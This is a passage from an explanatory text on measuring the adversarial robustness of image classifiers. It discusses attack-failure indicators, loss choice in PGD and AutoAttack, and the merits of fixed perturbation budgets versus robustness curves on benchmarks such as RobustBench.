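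Both kinds of score depend on which attacks and models the researchers include. If a third attack in the invented AttackBench example found distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the envelope would reach zero at 4 instead of 8, and the scores of attacks A and B would both fall to 0.33. Similarly, adding a very robust model would lower the index of every other defence.

An optimality score of 99.6% means an attack nearly matches the best results in the pool, but those results may be far from the true minimum distances. The 2026 pool contains only gradient attacks, so it can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients.

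Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its 4,000-query curve lies entirely below an established defence's 12,000-query curve. More queries can only lower the new curve, so it will stay below the established defence's current one. A stronger attack could also lower the established defence's curve, so the comparison doesn't prove which model is more robust.

### Diagnosing a search that ended badly

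An evaluator can also examine the search for signs of failure. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) describe six automatic checks and a fix for the problem each one detects.

| Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it | Replace the faulty operation with an approximation |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average the gradient over random points |
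| The attack found an adversarial example but returned an image that fails | Return the best image |
| The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or longer ones |
| The result fools a simplified model but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even without a distortion limit | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the gradient and random-point checks on a few images before the full attack, then runs the attack and checks what it returned, whether it had converged, and whether it worked on the full defence. If the attack still fails without explanation, the evaluator tries it without a limit.

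In the k-winners-take-all network, for example, a tiny change to the input can switch units on or off, which makes the loss jump. Under PGD, the network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 67% on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. The checks showed that the loss was unstable around all ten sampled images. On 23% of the images, PGD had found an adversarial example and then discarded it, and on 11% the search had not converged.

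Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points around the image, returned the best image instead of the last, and took more steps. Robust accuracy fell to 9%. With APGD, which didn't average the gradient, it had been 35% using cross-entropy loss and 28% using DLR loss. The repaired search still hadn't converged for 6% of the images, and it failed on two of ten images even with no limit on distortion, so 9% may also be too high.

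Some failures have simpler causes. One defence that combined several networks appeared to have a robust accuracy of 48% because its designers ran PGD for only 10 steps; running it for 100 steps reduced the accuracy to zero.

A warning does not show how large the error is. Pintor and colleagues found that APGD without a limit failed on some sampled images for six published defences. Among these, Stutz and colleagues' defence had an apparent robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255, and Rebuffi and colleagues' had 64% to 65%. When Scionis and colleagues tested networks by the same two groups in 2026, they measured robust accuracies of 0% and 61.9%. If the studies tested the same networks in the same way, the error was 90 points in the first case and two or three points in the second. The absence of warnings doesn't prove robustness either, because the checks cover only known kinds of failure.

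A search can also go wrong because it succeeds at the wrong task. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, compare two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within a budget of 8/255:

| | Probability of the true class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.196 | Failure |
| Second version | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.057 | Success |

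Maximising cross-entropy can select an image that fails to fool the model over one that succeeds, because this loss depends only on the probability of the true class. That probability can be low and still be the highest if the rest is spread over many wrong classes. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the difference between the highest wrong probability and the true one. Their proposal is close to the logit differences that Carlini and Wagner favoured in 2016, and it helps explain why AutoAttack doesn't rely on cross-entropy alone.

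### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed ε has practical advantages. Results from different years remain comparable if evaluators use the same attacks, images and budget, whereas an optimality score can change whenever someone adds an attack to the pool. A fixed budget also takes less computation when a defence is weak. *RobustBench* says its maintainers will replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. The 2026 sets don't yet meet that condition at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, where AutoAttack still does slightly better.

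A budget also defines what a defence is supposed to withstand. If its designers claim robustness up to 8/255, an adversarial example at 12/255 doesn't refute the claim. *RobustBench* tests models against the kind of perturbation used in their training, and its maintainers criticise an earlier benchmark for using excessively large perturbations. Risse and colleagues, who favour curves, accept that evaluators still need some idea of which perturbations count as small, especially when two curves cross. They argue that what counts as small should depend on the dataset rather than on custom.

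The customary budget may be a poor choice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that even simple detectors recognise almost all of its adversarial examples. Such an attack would rarely succeed against a system that screens its inputs. The paper also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases, so a ranking based on small CIFAR-10 images may not hold for larger ones. These objections apply to a particular attack and budget, and an evaluator could meet some of them by choosing a smaller ε. Publishing the whole curve with the customary budget marked keeps the result comparable with older ones and lets readers look up the budget that matters for their own use.
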